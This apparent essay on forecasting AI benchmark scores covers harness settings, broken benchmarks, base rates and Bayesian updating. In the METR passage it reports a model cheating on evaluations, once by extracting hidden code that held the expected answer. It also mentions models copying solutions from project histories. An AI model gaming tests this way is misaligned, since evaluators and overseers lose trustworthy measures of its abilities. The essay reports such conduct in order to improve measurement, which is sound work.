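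Before Astra's release, OpenAI had argued for such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings customers get. ARC Prize, which now publishes both scores, defends the standard harness because it puts every developer's model under the same conditions. A forecaster interested in what firms can buy should probably name the adapter, and one comparing developers should name the standard harness.

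Not specifying the harness also distorts comparisons over time. TNW found that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness, and admits that it did the same. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

A clause limiting cost might have excluded both of Astra's scores. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game completed, which comes to less than $18 per game. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, enough to pay people for over 1,000 games, and the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098.

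A question about "human level" performance also needs to specify a score. ARC-AGI-3 scores reflect how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public set, so "human level" could mean 48% or 100%.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three estimates because the model cheated so often:

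| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

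Suppose a question had asked whether METR would report a time horizon above 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting cheating as failure would have settled it as no, if METR's figure was accepted. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, so the criteria should also state whether to accept a figure that its publisher doesn't consider robust.

A question that depends on one organisation's report, such as METR's, also needs a rule for what happens if the report never appears. METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

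### When a benchmark loses its backers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects, with hidden tests to check whether the AI's fix works. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

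If about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, and a model can solve none of them without having memorised the answers, then a model that hasn't memorised them can score at most roughly 84%. A question about reaching 90% would then partly be about whether a model has memorised answers. The limit is uncertain, though, because Epoch AI had earlier cited analyses that put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later audited that too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some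 models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A fallback clause such as "use whatever OpenAI recommends instead" would have moved a question from Verified to Pro and then left it with no benchmark. It would also have mixed two scales. Scores on Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, while those on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight.

Others can still run the test despite OpenAI's withdrawal. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still lists it. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks and substantially upgraded its test software in February 2026, so its score for a model may differ from the developer's.

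AI Digest's 2025 survey had several such problems. AI Digest had to void a question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion because OpenAI removed the category. Most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed in July, and the survey's official result later moved from 66.3% to 72.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was 18.7%, so forecasters who projected growth from 25% were using the wrong baseline.

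One question in the 2026 survey, Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, has a clearer rule for missing results. It concerns an AI research benchmark whose tasks OpenAI controls, and it resolves as ambiguous if no 2026 results appear.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

No leaderboard can settle broad questions about AI progress. In its first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prize-worthy novels. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid one. FRI first reported this expected share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

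Critics objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster can expect a candidate to get 52% of the vote and still be 80% sure that she'll win. The same problem arises here, as an example with invented numbers shows. One panelist believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. FRI scores the answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average share:

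0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

Another panelist is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26% of his colleagues to call it rapid, so he also answers 26%. Readers can't tell from the reported figure which of the two views a panelist holds.

Some panelists may also have misunderstood the question. Its full text ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it.

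FRI corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question, because anyone can count the panel's votes in 2030, while people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. Asking about colleagues' votes is also useful when a panelist would choose the same scenario whatever happened. FRI added that the error hardly affects its main findings, because they rest on several pieces of evidence.

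That last reply is fair, and the correction makes the wording accurate. But we still can't tell how many panelists meant their numbers as probabilities, so the 23% is weak evidence for either reading. Critics suggested asking panelists separately for their own probability of rapid progress and for the probability that most votes will go to that scenario. FRI could score the second answer in 2030.

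Another objection was that panelists had no option below the slow scenario, in which AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. FRI replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and agreed to include that phrase when reporting the results. A vote for "slow" may therefore come from someone who expects much less progress than the scenario describes.

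### A specimen question on win rates

*What is the highest share of wins plus ties that OpenAI will report on GDPval for an AI system released in 2027?*

1. *The tasks are the 220 public ones, as they stood on 1 January 2027.* A fixed set prevents an easier or harder version from changing the answer midway.
2. *Human experts compare the work without being told which is the AI's, and ties count in full.* This excludes ratings from AI judges. Counting ties as half would put parity at 50%, but the question would then fail if OpenAI published only the combined figure.
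3. *Paying customers must be able to use the system, with the same tools and settings, by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2027.* The clause rules out experimental models and special test software. The time zone is there because even "end of day anywhere on Earth", the deadline that the AI Futures Project gave for the 2026 survey, left one reader asking which zone it meant.
4. *The score averages all attempts, and any attempt that exploits the test counts as a loss.* Picking the best of several attempts would reward luck. With public tasks, a system might also find the professional's answer online.
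5. *The system may cost at most $280 per task on average.* This is seven hours, the average time a professional needs, at $40 an hour, the minimum pay in the GDPval paper. A flat limit is cruder than GSO's method but easier to check against published prices.
6. *Only OpenAI's published scores count.* A single source avoids a repeat of the FrontierMath mismatch. The drawback is that OpenAI may be slow to grade its rivals' systems.
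7. *OpenAI must publish the score by 31 January 2028.* The extra month gives December releases a chance without leaving late results to the judge's discretion.
8. *If OpenAI publishes no qualifying score, the question is void, and a named judge who has not entered a forecast settles any dispute.* Voiding the question loses a data point, but a substitute benchmark would score people on something they never forecast.

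## Setting a starting estimate from base rates

AI Digest's 2026 survey asked what the best score on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the test made of freelance projects, would be on 31 December 2026. A forecaster could start from the RLI's earlier scores, the history of other hard benchmarks, contests such as chess, or surveys in which researchers predict when AI will do particular things. These reference classes give estimates from 5% to 76%.

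The survey closed on 25 January 2026, about eleven months before the deadline. The top score on that day is uncertain. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, still showed a top score of 2.5% on 9 February, but it had last been updated in October. A later table, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.75% with no release date for the result, though Brand and Burnham were citing it by 13 February. The two scores correspond to 6 and 9 projects out of 240. The estimates below start from 3.75%.

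### Why shares are projected in log-odds

Suppose the best system's rate of wins plus ties rises from 38% to 48% in four months (an invented case). Extending that rise in a straight line gives 78% after another year and 108% after two, while equal steps in log-odds give 76% and 92%.

Each step adds 0.41 to the log-odds, which raises the odds by half. A score of 38% means odds of 0.61 successes per failure, and 48% means odds of 0.92. At that pace, the odds reach 3.15 after a year and 10.8 after two.

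There's a better reason to use this scale than staying below 100%. Suppose a system has ability *a*, a task has difficulty *d*, and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

The log-odds of success are then *a* − *d*. If ability rises steadily, so do the log-odds, but the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which stretches the curve. A projection from the fast middle part will then tend to be too high near the top.

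The projection is also sensitive to small errors in the scores. The same method gives 63% after a year if the earlier score was really 43%, and 86% if it was 33%.

Faulty tasks can put the ceiling below 100%. If a system can solve at most a share *c* of the tasks, the forecaster should project ln(*p*/(*c* − *p*)) instead. With a ceiling of 84%, the rough limit that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified, the rise from 38% to 48% leads to 71% after a year and 81% after two. Graders' errors can have a similar effect on a win rate. But a ceiling can move when someone repairs the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) came with an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and a forecaster who had allowed for those errors would have needed to redo the forecast.

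When scores are near zero, one or two lucky projects can look like rapid growth. Going from 2 projects to 4 out of 240 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, about as much as going from 50% to 67%. A less serious problem is that a score of exactly zero has no log-odds. Statisticians often fix this by adding half a success and half a failure, which turns 0 out of 240 into 0.2%.

For the RLI, Scale Labs also has reviewers compare pairs of AI deliverables, and it converts the results into Elo ratings with the human professional's work fixed at 1,000. Newer models consistently rated higher than older ones, even while almost none of their work was acceptable to a client. A forecaster could have used these ratings to tell that the systems were improving, but not when they would start to produce finished projects.

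At the launch, reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of the failed projects they analysed, incomplete work in 35.7% and technical problems such as corrupt files in 17.6% (a project could have several faults). A truncated video or an unreadable file is probably easier to fix than an amateurish drawing, so there was reason to expect some quick gains, at least on projects with no other serious fault.

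### The benchmark's own trend

A benchmark's own scores are the obvious place to start, because they come from the right tasks, graders and scoring rule. But in January 2026 the RLI was only three months old, so it had a short record of scores.

The top score on the official leaderboard hadn't moved, which gives a forecast of 2.5% for December if that continues. With Opus 4.5 included, the best score had risen from 2.5% to 3.75%, or by 0.14 a month in log-odds. Eleven more months at that pace give 15%, while linear growth in percentage points gives 8%. A difference of three projects therefore changes the forecast from no progress to a fourfold rise.

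The forecaster could instead order the scores by the age of the models, since Scale Labs tested several old ones at the launch. Some of the models have dates in their names. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from June 2025, scored 0.83%; GPT-5, from August, scored 1.67%; and Opus 4.5, from November, scored 3.75%. The log-odds rose by 0.31 a month from the first to the last. If they kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 76% by the end of 2026.

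The second method is right to use the models' release dates, which are closer to when the capability appeared. A leaderboard's publication dates reflect when somebody paid for grading. But I trust the method less because it starts from only two completed projects. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had completed four, the projection would have been 30%.

Both methods fit a smooth line to scores that actually rise in jumps. Suppose the forecaster expects two important releases before the deadline, each equally likely to add 0.2 or 1.0 to the log-odds. Starting from 3.75%, the score reaches 5% if both gains are small, 11% if one is large and 22% if both are. Even though she knows the average pace exactly in this example, she can't tell whether the score will grow by half or rise sixfold. The chance that a release slips from December to January, past the deadline, would widen the range further.

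The RLI's top score has risen very unevenly since then. By 22 October 2026 it was 45 projects above its launch level, and 28 of those came in a single announcement in July, when the Center for AI Safety published results for three new models. The improved test setup also allowed at least $50 of computing per project, up from $30. A trend in the models' ability would not have accounted for that change.

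### How long other hard benchmarks lasted

The table shows other benchmarks that began with very low scores and have more history than the RLI had in January. It uses figures available by October 2026, so it includes results that a forecaster could not have known in January. The last column shows the average rise in log-odds per month.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Rise per month |
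|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 9%, January 2025 | 60.6%, October 2026 | 0.13 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, October 2025 | 21.25%, October 2026 | 0.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later | 0.32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 4%, March 2025 | 54%, December 2025 | 0.39 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5%, July 2025 | 98%, September 2026 | 0.49 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 1.1 |

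Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields, and ARC-AGI-2 is the set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and its starting score comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The developer, OpenAI, reported the 98% itself in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Two of the rows mix scores from different versions of a benchmark. The 60.6% score on Scale Labs' site is for a "Diamond" version of Humanity's Last Exam, which may be easier or harder than the original. Epoch AI had replaced the Tier 4 problem set by the time GPT-6 Astra was tested.

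Only part of this was known in late January. The best score on Tier 4 had reached 18.8% by late December, rising by 0.28 log-odds a month. At that pace, the RLI would rise from 3.75% to 46% in eleven months. At ARC-AGI-2's pace, it would reach 74%.

A rule of thumb gives a similar estimate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If saturation means 90%, and the score on the RLI took the full two years to rise there from 2.5%, it would pass 44% at the end of 2026. The average of the three estimates, taken in log-odds, is 55%.

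That now looks much too high, and the choice of cases is probably one reason, since people remember the benchmarks where scores rose quickly. A fair reference class would include every benchmark that launched with a top score below 10%, even those that nobody ran again after a year. Its base rate would presumably be lower.

The tasks also differ in how easily a computer can check the results. It can check a mathematical answer or a puzzle solution at once, so developers can generate huge numbers of similar problems and train on them, but it can't so easily check whether a client would accept an animated advertisement. SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath are therefore weaker guides to the RLI than they are to each other. GDPval, where human experts also compare finished work, would be a closer match, but its first published scores were already near 50%, so it has no early period of low scores to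 compare.

### Chess and Go

Contests between machines and professionals are a useful reference class because nobody disputes who won and because they go back much further than any current benchmark.

In February 1996, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scored 2 out of 6 points against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, counting draws as half a point. In a rematch fifteen months later, it scored 3.5 out of 6 and won. Its share of the points rose by 0.07 a month in log-odds. At the same pace, the score on the RLI would rise from 3.75% to 8% by the end of 2026.

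In Go, no program had beaten a professional without a handicap before October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. A forecaster in September 2015 had no wins to project a trend from. If she had looked to chess, she would have expected a long wait, because machines there took almost a decade to get from their first win against a grandmaster to beating the world champion.

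So chess gives an estimate of 8%, though this rests on only twelve games against one man. Judging by Go, almost anything can happen within half a year. Both games also have fixed rules and a clear result, so AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself millions of times. Freelancers' briefs have neither, so an AI can't practise on them in the same way. I think these cases are useful as a warning that the wait before the first success is a poor guide to the speed of progress afterwards, but not as a source of numbers for a one-year forecast.

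### Surveys that date what AI will do

AI Impacts, a research group, asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do particular tasks. In its 2016 survey, the combined forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving a truck by 2027 and working as a surgeon by 2053. In the 2023 survey, they gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028.

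These dates cover many kinds of work for which there is no benchmark, and they come from people who know the technology. They can also move a long way between rounds, as the survey's broadest questions show. Sarma and colleagues compare the 2022 and 2023 medians:

| What AI must be able to do | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years |
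| Automate all human labour fully | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years |

(RAND's staff had language models write most of the review and then checked it themselves; these figures come from AI Impacts' published survey.)

The 69-year gap between the rows is as troubling as the shifts. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job. Adoption might take years longer, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. According to the review, rewording a question without changing the definition can move the date by another ten to fifteen years.

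The date also depends on who is asked. The AI Futures Project reports that forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, 17 years earlier than AI Impacts' date, though for a slightly narrower definition. Respondents who expected such AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so a person's date for human-level AI apparently has little to do with how well they forecast the next twelve months.

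Such a date can be turned into an RLI score by assuming that the best system reaches 95% in 2047, when AI is predicted to outperform people at everything. Steady progress in log-odds from 3.75% then gives a score of 5% at the end of 2026. Using the 2060 date from the earlier survey gives 4%. Moving the date by 13 years therefore changes the one-year forecast by less than a percentage point.

The 5% is probably a low estimate, because an AI system should master the RLI long before it outperforms people at every task. Brand and Burnham note that the projects in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, and that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over an entire digital profession.

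### How predictable benchmark scores are

The most direct research on this, though a little old, is *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024), which used the results of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score across a large collection of tasks, and by 18 points for individual tasks. This suggests that broad benchmarks are easier to predict, since a jump on one kind of task has less effect on the average. But Owen knew how much compute each model had used. A forecaster looking a year ahead has to guess that too, and a forecast for the RLI also requires guessing the time limit, software and budget.

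More recent evidence comes from people's forecasts. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast in one survey for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, above the actual result of 81%, though forecasters in that survey were about right on benchmarks overall. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, the experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gave median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from newer scores that these experts were substantially underestimating progress.

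Converting those two medians to log-odds would have shown that they implied unusually slow progress. Going from 14% to 33% in four years is a rise of 0.023 in log-odds a month, less than a fifth of the slowest pace in the table of benchmarks. Some experts may have had a good reason to expect a sudden slowdown, but a forecaster whose estimate is this far from the base rate should be able to explain why.

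### Combining estimates that disagree

By this point the forecaster has five estimates for the RLI question. The usual way to combine them is a weighted average in log-odds, which keeps information she would lose by picking only one. The weights here are a judgement, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

| Basis of the estimate | Best score, end of 2026 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| RLI scores by publication date | 15% | 25% |
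| RLI scores by age of model | 76% | 15% |
| Other hard benchmarks | 55% | 40% |
| Deep Blue against Kasparov | 8% | 10% |
| AI Impacts' date of 2047 | 5% | 10% |

Other benchmarks get the most weight because they supply the most relevant history. The estimate by age of model gets less weight than its reasoning alone would justify because it depends on few projects. Chess and the survey measure something else, so they get little weight.

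The weighted average of the log-odds is −0.72, which corresponds to a probability of 33%. Equal weights would give 24%, or 47% if chess and the survey were left out. So the choice of weights matters about as much as anything else in the calculation, and reporting 33% without a wide interval overstates what the forecaster knows.

One way to get the 80% interval is from how much the five estimates disagree. Their weighted standard deviation is 1.39 in log-odds, so if the spread is bell-shaped on that scale, the interval runs from 8% to 74%. This method is crude because four of the estimates start from the same 3.75%, so an error in that figure would move them together, and because all five could agree and still be wrong.

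*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of work on AI forecasting systems, reports that 86% of the winning systems in an autumn 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. This is weak evidence that averaging helps, since the losing systems may have combined forecasts just as often. The synthesis also reports that adjusting the combined forecasts afterwards improved the systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The adjustment fits a straight line to past forecasts in log-odds. For example, if events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance have been happening 75% of the time, the line might multiply her log-odds by 1.3, which turns 70% into 75%. She needs a record of settled questions to fit that line, however, and in January 2026 nobody had a long record of forecasts on the RLI.

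### The market's estimate and the score so far

Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score by Dec 31, 2026?* is a play-money market that used the survey's question. Its prices on 7 February 2026 can be compared with the calculation above. The comparison combines Manifold's narrower ranges above 30%, and the columns don't sum to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Best score | Weighted calculation | Manifold |
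|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 14% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 17% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 15% | 24% |
| 30–50% | 23% | 29% |
| 50% or more | 30% | 22% |

The Manifold market's median was about 30%, close to the calculation's 33%, but its traders were more confident, with an 80% interval of roughly 12% to 68%. They put the most probability, 24%, on the 20–30% range.

On 22 October 2026 the top score was between 20% and 30%. Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%, or 51, 50 and 43 projects. If the top score is still in that range at the end of the year, the traders will have done better than the calculation, which gave too much weight to extremes. The equal-weight average of 24% will look best of all, but that could easily be luck because it is only one outcome. The traders were probably right to think a score below 10% unlikely in a year with several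 major releases.

The best score could still move out of its current range by 31 December. If it keeps rising at its average pace since the launch, it will reach 30% that day, which is the bottom of the next range. At the slower pace since July, it will reach 26%. If no one publishes a new result, it will stay at 21.25%. To reach 30%, a system would have to complete 72 projects, 21 more than Opus 5.5 did.

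The score that counts could also be lower than the one on the leaderboard, because the question has the same cost limit as the GSO question. For a system that completes 51 projects, the limit is the total price of the 51 cheapest projects plus the 51st-cheapest price for each of the other 189. Half of the projects cost clients $200 or less, so the average allowance per project must be below $200 and may be far below it. If the 51st-cheapest project cost $80, a system that spent $100 per project would be over the limit. Opus 5.5 is three projects above the 20% line, so a small downward adjustment by the judge, Eli Lifland, could move the answer into the range below 20%.

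## Calculating how far one benchmark result should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster expects the best AI system to win 40% of blind comparisons with professionals. A developer then announces that its new system won 132 out of 220, or 60%. Her estimate should rise to between 53% and 58% if she is forecasting how the system will do on more tasks of the same kind, but perhaps only to 44% if she is forecasting how often it will succeed in ordinary work. These numbers ignore ties and, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented.

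### Bayes' rule in odds form

Both answers come from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result if AI can do the job) / P(result if it can't)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, so the forecaster has to estimate how much more likely this result is if AI can do the job than if it can't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI can do a bookkeeper's job, which is odds of 0.43. She thinks 70% of systems that can do the job would score at least 60% on the benchmark, and 35% of systems that can't do it would too. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a score of at least 60% doubles her odds to 0.86, a probability of 46%. If developers have trained their systems on similar tasks, perhaps 60% of the systems that can't do the job would also score that high. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.17, and the same score would raise her probability only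 to 33%.

Kaur (2026) makes the same point about safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If an attack draws harmful answers from safe and unsafe models equally often, even a 90% success rate is no evidence about which kind of model the tester has.

### Updating a forecast of the score

A forecast of a win rate has to cover every possible rate *p*, so she applies the rule to all of them at once. A convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which gives each rate a weight proportional to

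*p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1)

With *a* = 8 and *b* = 12, the mean is 8/20 = 40%, and the 80% interval runs from about 26% to 54%. She can think of this prior as 20 earlier tasks, of which the AI won 8.

The new result is 132 wins and 88 losses, which has a probability proportional to *p*^132 × (1 − *p*)^88. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is a Beta distribution with *a* = 140 and *b* = 100. Its mean is 140/240 = 58%, with an 80% interval from 54% to 62%.

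The test outweighs her prior by eleven to one, which is right only if the 220 tasks are independent. They probably aren't. A system that can't build a working spreadsheet will fail many accounting tasks for the same reason, and the tenth such failure tells her little that the first didn't. Statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative:

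*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group of similar tasks, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. GDPval's public set has five tasks for each of 44 occupations. With a correlation of 0.2 within occupations, the 220 tasks give as much information as 122 independent tasks, and the posterior mean is 57%. Even with a perfect correlation, they would be equivalent to 44 independent tasks, one for each occupation. The number can fall to 40 only if results are correlated across whole sectors. With about 24 tasks per sector, a correlation of 0.19 is enough.

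If the 220 tasks carry only as much information as 40 independent ones, she counts the result as 24 wins and 16 losses. Her posterior then has *a* = 32 and *b* = 28, with a mean of 53% and an 80% interval from 45% to 62%. The likelihood ratio between a true win rate of 60% and one of 40% is then 26, compared with 56 million if all 220 tasks are independent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors on real tests with and without an allowance for related questions. The allowance made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The effective sample size shrinks by the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions are equivalent to about 1,030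 independent ones. For GDPval's 220 tasks to have an effective sample size of 40, the ratio would have to be 2.3. That is within Miller's range, but GDPval's tasks have less in common than questions about one passage, so 40 is probably a low estimate.

Extra attempts at the same tasks add less information than extra tasks. Each of OpenAI's 2025 scores rests on 1,980 verdicts on only 220 tasks. In an example of Miller's where task difficulty is spread evenly, three attempts at each of 220 tasks give as much information as one attempt at each of 396 tasks, and no number of attempts at the 220 gives more than one attempt at each of 660. A forecaster who treated 1,188 wins out of 1,980 as independent results would be far too confident in the estimate.

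For small tests, the method used to calculate the interval also matters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated tests containing groups of related questions. Only a Bayesian model that represented the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

### From a test score to ordinary work

The forecaster now wants to know how often the system would match a professional on ordinary assignments. She expresses this rate in log-odds and treats her uncertainty as bell-shaped on that scale.

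1. Her prior is 40%, or −0.41 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.8.
2. The test result is 60%, or +0.41.
3. She expects systems to do better on the test than in real work by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Subtracting 0.5 from the result leaves −0.09, which corresponds to 48%.
4. The weight on the adjusted result is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances: 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.49) = 0.57.
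5. She moves that fraction of the way from her prior to the adjusted result: −0.41 + 0.57 × (−0.09 + 0.41) = −0.23, or 44%.

Her 80% interval narrows only from 19–65% to 29–61%. The calculation leaves out sampling error, but including it would change the estimate only from 44.3% to 43.9%, even if the test were equivalent to just 40 independent tasks. A test with thousands of tasks would be little better for this purpose, because most of her remaining uncertainty is about how much performance on the test differs from performance on the job.

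Her estimate depends heavily on what she assumes about that gap:

| Expected advantage of the test | SD of the gap 0.3 | SD 0.7 | SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (the test understates ability) | 68% | 58% | 48% |
| 0 | 58% | 51% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 44% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 36% | 37% | 39% |

In the bottom row, her estimate falls even though the score is 20 points above her prior. If the test's advantage is 1.0, a system that succeeds in 40% of ordinary work should score 64% on the test, and this one scored only 60%.

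A gap of 1.0 in log-odds is plausible. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes that AI had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. Even after that adjustment, the approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. With a gap that size, a benchmark score of 60% corresponds to an approval rate of 36%, which is 0.98 lower in log-odds.

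The forecaster shouldn't simply copy that figure. SWE-bench Verified relies on automated tests, while GDPval uses human graders, who can already mark down clumsy work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. METR also found weak evidence that approval rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference shrank when it looked only at models that were the best available when released.

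### Why scores run ahead of ordinary work

One reason is that models may have seen the tasks in training. OpenAI first noticed this in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the release of the web framework Django that had introduced the parameter. The 31 tasks are 6% of the benchmark. If a model scored 80% and solved all 31 only because it remembered them, it would otherwise have scored 74%, a difference of about 0.35 in log-odds.

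OpenAI expects less of this on GDPval because professionals wrote the tasks privately. But later models may have trained on the 220 public ones.

Developers also tune models to well-known tests. Epoch AI notes that some people have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model. Tuning widens the gap between performance on the test and at work only if it helps more on the test. A model that learns to check its slides for overflowing text, for example, improves at the test and at work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI testing, cites a European Commission review that lists misaligned incentives and the risk of gaming among nine systemic faults in benchmarks.

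A developer can mislead forecasters by publishing only its best score, even if it measured every score honestly. Suppose it runs five equally hard tests of 220 tasks each, its true win rate on each test is 60%, and it announces only the best result. On average, that result will be 1.16 standard errors above the true win rate. This is about 4 percentage points if the tasks are independent, and about 9 if they are so correlated that they give only as much information as 40 independent tasks. The forecaster should therefore ask how likely the published score was as the best of five results.

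Evidence that developers do this is indirect. Only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers in a review cited by *EvalSafetyGap* used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often can't tell a lucky score from a real gain. On the other hand, some forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, to avoid scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why the median forecast of 62% was so far below the published score of 82%.

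Complete instructions also contribute to the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that at work, it often takes effort to find out what the task is. GPT-5's poorer results with shortened requests and the low scores on GDPx are both consistent with this explanation. But the difference between the top scores on GDPx and GDPval doesn't isolate the effect of missing context, because the tasks, fields and scoring rules differ too. Epoch AI raises a related concern about RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Its tasks give clear feedback and rarely run in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

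### Why four good scores aren't four pieces of evidence

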